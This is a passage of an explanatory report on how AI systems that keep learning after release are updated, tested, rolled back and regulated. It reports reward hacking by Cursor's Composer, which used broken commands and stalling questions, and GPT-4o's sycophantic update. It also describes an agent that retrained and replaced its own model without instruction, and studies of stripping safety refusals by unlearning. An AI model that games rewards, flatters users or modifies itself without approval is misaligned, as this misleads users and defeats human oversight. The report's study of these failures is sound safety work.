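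Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, show that the outcome of unlearning depends on the order of past training. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets, placing the safety data first, second, third or fourth, and tried to remove the safety training in the same way each time. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the average log-probability of refusals fell by 14.9 when the safety data came first, but by only 2.9 when the safety data came last. Damage to other skills also depended on the order. Accuracy on school maths problems after unlearning varied by over 20%.

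The proof concerns simple linear models. If two models learned the same data in opposite orders, gradient ascent multiplies part of the difference between them at every step. If that part grew by 10% a step, it would be about 117 times as large after 50 steps. A method that uses only the data to be deleted treats both models alike, so it can't bring both close to the same retrained model. The result doesn't apply to methods that also use the remaining data or that prepare for deletion during training, which is another reason to keep records.

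In most of these tests, the most recent lesson was the slowest to remove. Removing it by rerunning training, however, takes less compute than removing older lessons that way, so a developer might rerun recent updates and use approximate methods for older ones.

Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, study deletion in a continual learner directly. They add random noise to the weights so that nobody could reliably tell the published model from a retrained one. The learner uses a penalty of strength λ to stay close to its previous weights. If the loss has positive curvature of at least μ, their bound on a lesson's remaining influence shrinks with every later task by the factor

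ρ = λ/(λ + μ).

With μ = 1, less than 0.01% of the original bound remains after 90 tasks if λ = 9, compared with 40% if λ = 99. The stronger penalty protects old skills better, but for the same reason it keeps the unwanted lesson for longer, which is the conflict between retention and deletion described in the theoretical argument.

They also tested a correction that uses stored curvature to estimate the retrained weights. On 30 small image tasks, it came about ten times closer to those weights than letting earlier learning fade, and took 269 seconds, compared with 951 for retraining. The error roughly doubled when deletion requests reached back past earlier deletions, as real users' requests would. Only the last three layers of the network were trained, so the setup was very different from a language model. The simplest version adds noise only to the published copy, which is a problem for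 CodeBot because the internal copy that goes on learning may still contain the deleted data. Hu and colleagues offer a stricter version that covers both copies.

### Whether removed knowledge comes back

Approximate unlearning often hides knowledge that further training can bring back, even if the new data don't contain it. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), a model unlearned a set of news articles and was then trained on ordinary instructions that were unlikely to overlap with them. Its score on questions about the articles rose from 40.2 to 58.1, but its score for reproducing their exact words rose only from 12.3 to 14.3. This is weak evidence that exact strings, such as passwords, are less likely to come back.

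*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, reported that training on even loosely related text could restore removed knowledge, and attributed this mainly to the shared topic. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the benchmark's sets of text differed in size, so some models had trained for more steps than others. With equal numbers of steps, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On one set of questions about Harry Potter, training on meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as training on text about the books.

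Yoon and colleagues think similar sentence structure matters more. They used a Llama model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. Further training on other facts about the same authors restored few of the deleted names. Training on questions in the same form as the deleted ones, but about different authors, restored far more. Rewording the unwanted material in many ways before unlearning it reduced the problem. Configuration files look much alike, so training CodeBot on one customer's settings might revive another's deleted settings.

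*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests an explanation. Unlearning may make a model less likely to express some knowledge without removing it, and related training can then make the model more likely to express it again. The theory covers only knowledge from fine-tuning, but that includes what CodeBot would learn after release.

Removed knowledge doesn't always return after further training. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking still scored well below their original levels after training on Wikipedia text.

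Later deletions can undo earlier ones too. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested image classifiers over a long series of deletions. With one method, most of the data removed in rounds 35 to 60 later became recognisable again, although each deletion had worked at the time. *CATA* (2026) reports partial recovery of deleted classes, and *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (2026) describes the same problem alongside a gradual loss of knowledge the model was meant to keep. However, *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) found that later deletions only mildly affected earlier ones in a model that handles images and text. That test had only five deletions, so it provides little evidence about a long series.

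A developer can check a deletion once if the model is frozen, but a model that keeps learning could recover the deleted information at any update, so the developer would have to repeat the check after each one. The check also needs some record of what was deleted. The developer could keep a hash of the password and compare it with hashes of strings in CodeBot's output, which would catch an exact leak. But this wouldn't show how close CodeBot was to leaking the password, and it wouldn't work for a fact that CodeBot could phrase in many ways. Exact deletion largely avoids the need for repeated checks, because harmless training can't revive information that the current weights were never trained on.

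### What each kind of rollback loses

Suppose the inspector confirms on day 100 that the password came from a lesson on day 10. Where CodeBot stored that lesson determines what the developer loses by removing it.

| Action | What CodeBot loses | What may survive | Earlier test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole checkpoint from day 9 | 91 days of lessons, for all users | Copies in logs, replay stores and notes | Apply again if the developer tested that checkpoint |
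| Remove one customer's adapter | Everything it learned for that customer | Lessons that other adapters or the shared model took from the same data | Results for the shared model apply again to that customer |
| Delete one text entry | One lesson | Duplicates, and later notes based on the entry | Don't cover the new combination of notes |

Deleting a note loses the least but is the easiest action to get wrong, because it works only if someone finds the right note and everything derived from it. Restoring a checkpoint removes the lesson from the weights even if nobody knows exactly what CodeBot learned. Saving older versions of an adapter would make restoring lose less, since the developer could return the customer's adapter to day 9 without changing anyone else's.

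A developer could also delay the choice. CodeBot might keep each new lesson as text for 30 days, and the developer would train it into the weights only if nobody had objected by then. The developer could then fix most faults that surface quickly by deleting one entry for each. This would not have helped with the password, because the inspector found it 90 days later.

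## Observations of products updated from use

Unlike the models in these experiments, deployed products have customers, whose use can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for and show how long those faults take to come to light. Observing these products is much less useful for establishing causes, because a company usually changes several things at once and leaves no comparable group of users on the old version. Companies do run A/B tests, in which a small group of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one, but outsiders see only the results that a company decides to publish.

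Companies also decide how much to explain about their updates. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and published a short account that Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, criticised as "relatively thin". Three days later OpenAI published a much fuller account, which he welcomed. Without it, outsiders would probably not know that some of OpenAI's own testers had doubts about the update.

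### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each combining many small changes to its training, so the model did not learn continuously. The April update is relevant here because it used customers' reactions as a reward, as in the CodeBot scenario.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail. OpenAI already trained the model with several reward signals, covering things like correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and included changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept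 sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) in check.

OpenAI has not published the weight of each signal, but invented numbers can show how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback makes up a share w of the total reward, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w overall and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3w. The flattering answer scores higher once w is above one third. Two changes that each moved a fifth of the weight to feedback would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would put the flattering answer ahead. This fits OpenAI's remark that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

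Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

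ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April. The rollout finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

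### What the episode shows about each requirement

The testing failed even though OpenAI had written down the behaviour it wanted. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its specification for model behaviour had a section against sycophancy. But OpenAI had not turned that section into a test that an update had to pass.

The A/B test was a poor substitute because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably also reward it during the trial. A developer whose system learns from its users therefore needs some tests that don't depend on their approval. Of the checks used, only the testers' impressions picked up the problem, and they were also the hardest to quantify.

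The update was easier to audit from inside OpenAI than from outside. The company knew which update had caused the trouble and still had the previous version, but a week after the release it could say only that several of the changes "may have played a part". It had not announced the update in advance, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's system prompts and compared the one from the update with the one from after the rollback. Even if the extracted text was accurate, the comparison might have shown part of the repair instead of the cause, because OpenAI had changed the prompt as an emergency measure.

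The rollback worked. OpenAI had a good version to return to and lost only one update's intended improvements along with the fault. It could not undo the advice people had already received, and restoring the old weights would also leave in place any memories of users that ChatGPT had saved in the meantime. OpenAI said it had seen cases in which memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

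The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release, even on the basis of testers' impressions. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first and to explain the known limitations of its changes, even subtle ones. These commitments are sensible for a company that releases an update every few months, but they would be much harder to keep with several updates a day.

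### Cursor's training on live use

Cursor already works at that speed. Its autocomplete model, Tab, predicts what a programmer will do next and offers a suggestion if it is confident enough. Jain and co-authors (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user will accept a suggestion, the expected reward for showing it is

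0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of a suggestion.

The training method explains why Cursor updates so often. It estimates how to change the weights θ from

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π_θ(a|s) · R(s, a)],

where J is the average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model does, π_θ(a|s) is the probability that it does this, and R is the reward. The formula makes an action more likely if it earned a positive reward and less likely if it earned a negative one. But the average must cover actions taken by the current model. As soon as Cursor changes the weights, its existing data come from an older model, so it has to deploy the new one to collect more. In September 2025, rolling out a checkpoint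 and gathering the data for the next step took between 1.5 and 2 hours. Deployment is therefore a step within training, and any delay for testing slows down the learning.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the total number of accepted suggestions would hardly have changed if programmers worked as before. Nearly all of the gain came from not showing suggestions that people didn't want. That is useful in an editor, but it is a modest gain from so many requests. Jain and co-authors describe no test before each rollout, though Cursor may run some. Their simplified reward is also the same for secure and insecure code if the user accepts it.

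Cursor tests each Composer checkpoint before release. Jackson and colleagues say the tests include CursorBench, the company's own software engineering benchmark, but they mention no safety evaluation. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. The published results include no margin of error. The first two measures also seem close to what the training rewards, so this test may have the same weakness as OpenAI's.

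Composer learned to exploit its reward, for example through the deliberately broken commands described in the introduction. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions are often a good idea, so this fault was harder to recognise than a broken command. Without intervention, the model would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

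Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real use makes such cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but a programmer with work to finish will complain, so each exploit serves as a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

This argument is persuasive for faults that users notice and dislike. But many users liked the fault in the GPT-4o update, at least at first, and users may not notice a security hole in working code for months. The argument also depends on users wanting the product to behave well. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversations on Twitter, and in March 2016 the company took it offline in less than a day because users had led it to post racist and other offensive messages. Some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat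 their words, so the case is better evidence about hostile users than about how quickly a model's learning goes wrong.

Cursor also corrects faults differently from OpenAI. In both cases it describes, it fixed the incentive and continued training, and it doesn't mention restoring an older checkpoint. Continuing training keeps what else the model has learned, but the unlearning experiments suggest that a later update could bring back a habit that training had removed.

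### The time a safety evaluation takes

Neither company says in these accounts how long a full safety evaluation takes, so any comparison with Cursor's five hours is rough. OpenAI's description suggests that five hours would be far too short. Its internal experts spend "significant time" with each new model before release. For the most capable models, the company also tests whether they help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and has people inside and outside the company try to make them misbehave. More computers would speed up the automated tests but do little to speed up the work done by people.

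The GPT-4o timeline is a better-documented comparison. OpenAI concluded that the update was bad about three days after the rollout began, with hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT. In three days, Composer at its fastest pace would go through 14 updates, and Tab 36 to 48. The rollback took about as long as another five Composer updates. If a fault like GPT-4o's appeared in a product updated this often, the developer would first have to find which of more than a dozen versions introduced it, and might have trained several later versions on conversations influenced by the fault.

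If a thorough evaluation took just one week, Composer could be 34 updates further on by the time the results arrived. The developer could run quick tests on every update and a thorough evaluation on one checkpoint a week, but each thorough result would describe an old version. Its value would depend on whether the current model was still close enough to that version. In the experiments described earlier, no measure of distance was reliable enough for a safety limit.

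A developer could instead give volunteers the rapidly changing model and everyone else a checkpoint that has passed the slower evaluation. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's loop that sends updated weights back to the live service, and suggests validating it first on users who opt in. Splitting users this way seems the most practical arrangement for a shared model, since it keeps the fast feedback that the training method needs. However, volunteers may want different things than other users do, and a small group produces less data, which matters because Jackson and colleagues report that their method needs large batches to make progress.

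The problem could soon get harder. Jackson and colleagues expect coding models to work unattended for hours, so users would judge finished work instead of single edits. That should make feedback clearer but rarer. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, and each version would need its own tests.

### A verbal habit that outlived its cause

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) is OpenAI's most detailed public account of tracing an unwanted behaviour, in this case its models' frequent mentions of goblins. It reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar. Staff checked its verbal habits and found that its use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't look alarming, but the habit grew in later models. By GPT-5.4, staff could see that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced only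 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That works out at nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with these words higher. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model used that personality, but as training went on, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the personality. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the others, much as narrow training changed broader behaviour in the safety experiments.

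The habit could also pass from one model to the next. Developers often train a model on answers that an earlier version generated, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex.

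The habit was harmless, but it is the best evidence from a product that removing the source of a learned behavior doesn't remove the behavior. The hypothetical CodeBot relearned a leaked password from its own suggestions in a similar loop. OpenAI could trace the habit because it had kept its training outputs and because "goblin" is easy to count. Even so, about four months passed between the first clear sign and the end of the Nerdy personality. A growing tendency to overlook security flaws would probably take longer to trace, because there is no single word to search for.

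### What is in use in December 2026

News coverage from October to December 2026 describes no frontier general-purpose model whose weights update automatically during use, though a company could run one without announcing it. According to Inc. Russia, developers keep their models' knowledge current by connecting them to web search or databases, or by updating the models themselves, which can cost millions of dollars.

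Composer comes closest to being an exception. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, version 2.5 rivals Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at software engineering for a fraction of the price, so live training is not confined to weak models. But Composer is a specialist model, and Cursor's published results from live training are for the older version 1.5. Cursor credits the improvements in version 2.5 to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. Live feedback therefore seems to add small gains between named releases without replacing those releases.

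Models that edit weights directly remain experiments. According to The Rio Times, a team at MIT reported on 2 November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, Barez suggests that Astra could probably do this only because its training had included earlier experiments by people. The models it edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), the preprint from six American universities mentioned in the introduction, calls for a person to approve every model that has modified itself.

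An agent with access to its own weights and to training tools may update itself without approval. In a controlled experiment reported in Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), a coding agent on a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model it ran on without being told to.

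## Rules for systems that change after approval

OpenAI and Cursor largely decide for themselves which tests an update must pass. In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it, and usually has to apply again before making a significant change. A device that learned every week could need a new application every week. To address this, the FDA lets manufacturers get future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Manufacturers' use of these plans provides some of the best available evidence of which rules for changing AI systems are workable.

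### How a change control plan works

A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again, provided it follows the plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the changed device should reach. It also covers how often updates will happen, whether a person or software will carry them out, and whether every device will get the same update.
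- The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks set in advance.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

The protocol must keep test data away from the people developing the model. If an update fails its tests and the plan itself is at fault, the manufacturer must record the failure and withhold the update. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for returning devices to an earlier version and how users will see which version produced a result.

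The most useful recommendation for a learning system is to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose an update passes if the share of emergencies the device detects falls by no more than 2 percentage points from the previous version. Ten updates could each pass and together lower that share by 20 points. If every version must also stay within 2 points of the original, the total loss can't exceed 2 points, apart from measurement error.

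The guidance is not binding, but the underlying law is. Departing from an authorised plan would generally make a device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction.

### One change inside a plan and one outside it

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care monitor that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real episodes it detects) stays within a set margin of the original device's.

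The example leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 2 points. The manufacturer has to show that the new sensitivity is above 88%. After retraining, the monitor gives far fewer false alarms and detects 89.5% of episodes in the test. If the test contained 4,000 episodes, the 95% confidence interval starts at about 88.5%, and the update passes. With 1,000 episodes, the interval starts at 87.6%, and the same result fails. A manufacturer that wants tight limits therefore needs a lot of test data. If the update passes, the manufacturer changes the label, informs users and records the change, but doesn't need a new application.

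In the second scenario, retraining leaves sensitivity and false alarms unchanged, but the monitor can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this but has to apply again first, because the plan allowed the retraining but included no method for testing predictions.

The manufacturer needs a new application here because it wants to make a new claim about the device. Requiring applications for new claims works reasonably well for a monitor, since an unadvertised ability to predict instability is unlikely to hurt anyone. It works less well for CodeBot, because if CodeBot became good at exploiting security flaws, the ability would be dangerous whether or not its developer advertised it.

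### From a discussion paper to 43 devices

The FDA proposed change control plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version in December 2024. According to Healthcare Dive, the final version was largely consistent with the draft but added a section on version control. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), and its summary describes the same three parts. The agency also planned to finalise guidance for medical devices in general, according to its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*.

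Few manufacturers use the plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found one for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They call this a possible missed opportunity and think there are barriers that nobody has identified. But the plans are optional, as officials explained in the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025). Some manufacturers may not update their devices often enough to need one.

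The guidance explicitly covers continuous learning, by which the FDA means that software changes the model automatically. The FDA says it will consider plans for such changes and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them. However, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices on the market in December 2024 as "locked", meaning their algorithms couldn't adapt over time. It isn't clear whether any authorised device has begun to learn continuously since. The plans are therefore good evidence that a regulator can approve planned retraining in advance, but very little evidence about continuous learning.

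Monitoring after sale is also unsettled. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee how AI devices perform in use. In September 2025 the FDA was still asking the public how best to measure that performance.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act uses a similar idea. Its main rules for learning systems apply to "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The Act calls the company responsible for developing a system its "provider".

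| Article | Requirement or definition | What it leaves open for a learning system |
|---|---|---|
| 3(23) | A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't plan it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose | When a gradual change becomes substantial |
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help identify risks and substantial modifications | Whether the logs must show what the system learned from which data |
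| 15(4) | Providers of systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs | How much reduction is enough |
| 43(4) | A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count as one | How specific the description must be |
| 72 | The provider must collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime | How quickly monitoring must find a fault |

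Article 15(4) addresses the problem of systems learning from data that their own outputs have shaped. For example, if a hiring system learns from which applicants did well at interview, but only those it ranked highly were interviewed, it gets no data on whether it was wrong about the others. The article also requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, which should cover some harmful drift, but it doesn't mention catastrophic forgetting.

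Article 43(4) is the closest equivalent to the FDA's plan. The FDA reviews each plan, but under the Act the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for a learning system. An inspector who found a fault after a year might have no record of the events that caused it.

Developers haven't yet had to follow the Act's high-risk rules. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, the rules show what legislators thought reasonable, but not whether developers can comply.

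### Small updates that add up

CodeBot probably wouldn't count as high-risk, because ordinary programming isn't one of the uses the Act lists. But the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and in July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how these apply when a model changes. If the original provider keeps developing a model after release, the Commission treats it as the same model. The provider must keep its documentation up to date and, if the model is among the most capable, keep assessing its risks. This is sensible, since otherwise a company that updates as often as Cursor would release a new model every few hours, but it also means that no single update automatically counts as a new model.

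The rule is different for a company that modifies someone else's model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. As a rough guide, the company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Suppose the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit is 10²⁴, and each update takes 10²¹. Each update is far below the limit, but if they count together, the company reaches it after 1,000 updates, or about seven months at one every five hours. The guidelines refer to the computation used for "the modification", and it isn't clear whether this means one update or the whole series. Counting them together seems the better reading, because otherwise a company could avoid the limit by dividing its training into small steps.

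Even the total computation would be a poor guide to safety, since Qi and colleagues needed only ten training examples to remove most of a model's refusals. A column in Mint (October 2026) says that a small model that keeps learning could become far more capable than its size suggests without reaching any threshold that triggers scrutiny. The FDA's comparison with the original version handles small changes better because it measures the system's performance rather than the computation used to change it.

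### Who answers for what a system learned after sale

The Mint column, by a partner at the law firm Trilegal, also asks who should pay when a model causes harm through something it learned after sale. In its example, a law firm's model learns from every opinion the firm writes and every correction a partner makes. The model might become exceptionally good at finding legal loopholes, including ones criminals could exploit, and no test before release would have detected this.

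The column proposes dividing responsibility as it is divided for electricity, where the power company is responsible for the supply up to the meter and the household for the wiring and appliances beyond it. An AI developer would have to build safeguards that survive continual learning. If it did, it would not be liable for what customers trained the model to do. The businesses that deploy the model would be strictly liable, so they would have to pay for any harm, however careful they had been.

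This has some appeal when a customer trains its own copy on its own data, because the customer chooses what the model learns. It also spares victims from having to prove negligence. But developers couldn't yet honestly claim to have met their condition, because no experiment described above showed that safeguards survive more than a few updates. A small law firm would also be liable for weight changes it cannot inspect.

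The comparison with electricity does not hold for a product like Composer, because Cursor, not the customer, decides what the shared model learns. If one customer's habits introduced a security hole into another customer's code, it would make little sense to hold the second customer responsible.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive focuses more on control. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer generally can't avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared later if the defect came from a software update under the manufacturer's control. A company that substantially modifies a product outside that control can itself count as the manufacturer. The directive compensates individuals for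 harm such as injury or damage to personal property, so a business that lost money because of CodeBot's faulty code would have to rely on its contract or other law.

Another reply to the column is that existing law can handle these systems if developers update their models in discrete, logged releases. As Barez notes in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, liability frameworks assume that someone made an identifiable decision. Cursor makes such a decision whenever it releases a checkpoint. A court could ask which version wrote the code, what tests that version had passed and whether releasing it was reasonable, as it could for any other software.

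This seems right for a shared model, but less convincing for a million personal copies that change without anyone approving a release. Even with a perfect log, it can be hard to prove which conversations taught a model to do something, because the attribution tools described earlier are limited. And if automatic tests approve an update every five hours, the human decision that matters is which tests to use. Courts would probably have to judge whether that choice was reasonable, much as the FDA does when it reviews a plan.

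### What carries over to a general-purpose model

Much of the FDA's procedure would work outside medicine. CodeBot's developer could set pass marks before training, keep the test data separate, compare every version with the original and withhold any that fails. Its plan might allow retraining on accepted and rejected suggestions if the attack success rate stays within one percentage point of the original's. If both versions comply with 5% of harmful requests, the developer needs to test about 1,800 requests to rule out a rise of more than one point with 95% confidence. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used only 240 requests, but the larger number is practical for automatic tests of one shared model.

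The fixed purpose is the hardest part to transfer. The intensive-care monitor has one job, and doctors can determine afterwards whether a patient became unstable. The FDA recommends testing the performance an update is meant to change and any other performance it might affect. A manufacturer can list everything that matters for the monitor, but nobody could do so for CodeBot, whose users can ask for almost anything. Narrow training can also change how a model behaves on unrelated questions, so a plan that limits what the developer intends to change can't limit everything the model might learn.

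Using the same test data many times can also bias the results, because developers gradually learn what scores well. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this. A manufacturer that updates a device once a year can manage it fairly easily. If CodeBot were updated as often as Composer, its developer would need a steady supply of new test questions.

Local learning is also much easier to manage in hospitals. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software for particular sites and tests it against patient outcomes before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an earlier proposal to run standard tests on medical devices while they learn, but as noted above, they don't think this would work for general-purpose systems. They add that voluntary measures won't be enough, since some developers will choose not to adopt them.

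The FDA's record suggests that it is cautious about general-purpose models, even those that don't learn after deployment. According to the Congressional Research Service, none of the roughly 1,450 AI devices the agency has authorised appears to use generative AI. In March 2026 the agency gave "breakthrough" status to a patient-facing generative application from RecovryAI, but this status doesn't permit the company to sell it.

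Some people have suggested regulating generative AI more like a health care provider than a device. A doctor keeps learning after qualifying, and regulators don't approve each new thing she learns. They rely on supervision, complaints and the power to withdraw her licence. Proposals for continuous certification of AI resemble this approach. But a doctor's bad habit harms only her own patients, whereas an update to a shared model could spread a similar fault to every user within hours.

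## What published research agendas ask for

A regulator would need better tools for testing and controlling systems that learn before it could apply rules like the FDA's to CodeBot. Four recent research agendas propose such tools. They record expert judgement, not results, and they overlap in authorship and ideas. Barez wrote the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay and co-wrote the preprint by Pacchiardi and colleagues, and the research group Aether recommends much of that preprint in its posts.

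### The four agendas

Barez lists four needs:

- a theory of what "safe" means for a system that changes, including limits on drift and triggers for new tests
- tools that track how a model's internal features change as it learns
- architectures that people can monitor, with separate stable and changeable parts and logs of what the system learned
- regulation that treats evaluations as temporary, so that each report states how long it should hold and what would end it sooner

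He is especially hopeful about the internal tools. Pacchiardi and colleagues focus instead on observing behaviour, which they think evaluators can forecast from many recorded runs without precisely understanding the model's internals. Observing behaviour seems the better place to start, because behavioural tests already exist and the refusal direction was a poor guide to how often a model refused.

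The 23 researchers at the seminar described by Kanan and colleagues cared more about efficiency. They asked for more efficient ways to measure forgetting, studies of how a model's size and design affect it, and benchmarks that resemble real use. They also wanted systems to learn quickly from their context and periodically transfer what they learn into their weights. In one talk, Barbara Hammer argued that people need to understand how and why a learning model has changed, but audit logs and rollback don't appear in the seminar's main recommendations.

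Subramani and colleagues (2026), in Aether's sequence of posts *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, would rather have systems store what they learn as text that people can read and undo. One of the posts, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, distinguishes bounded updates from unbounded ones, which let a system move arbitrarily far from its tested checkpoint. According to the post, most of the risks are likely to be much worse when updates are both unbounded and hard to read. Subramani and colleagues also want experiments on how a system's goals change. For example, researchers could train a model to pursue different goals in different settings, then put it in a situation where the goals conflict. None of the other three agendas proposes this.

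The seminar's preference for moving lessons into weights conflicts with Aether's preference for text. A developer could partly combine the two by putting text lessons through the trial period described above, then testing each lesson before moving it into the weights.

### Letting a system learn under test

Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to build sandboxes, controlled settings in which a system can learn for a long time before release. A sandbox for CodeBot would work as follows:

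1. The evaluator starts many copies of CodeBot from the same checkpoint.
2. Each copy works through a long series of sessions. The evaluator can write the requests in advance, have simulated users react to CodeBot's answers, or let CodeBot choose its next task.
3. Each copy gets feedback from fixed rules, simulated users or its own review of its work, and updates itself as it would in the product.
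4. At regular intervals, the evaluator switches learning off, tests the copy's skills and safety, and switches learning on again.

The pause stops CodeBot from learning directly from the tests, but a developer who keeps whichever updates score best is still fitting CodeBot to those tests. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2026) calls for cheap, fast tests that developers can run often without causing models to overfit.

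A prototype already exists for measuring a system without disturbing it. *ContextEcho* (2026) describes copying a long coding session at chosen points and asking the copy test questions while the original session continues. A second copy gets filler text of the same length instead of the real history. The difference between their scores shows how much the session's content, separately from its length, changed the model's behaviour. The method measures drift within a session, not changes to the weights.

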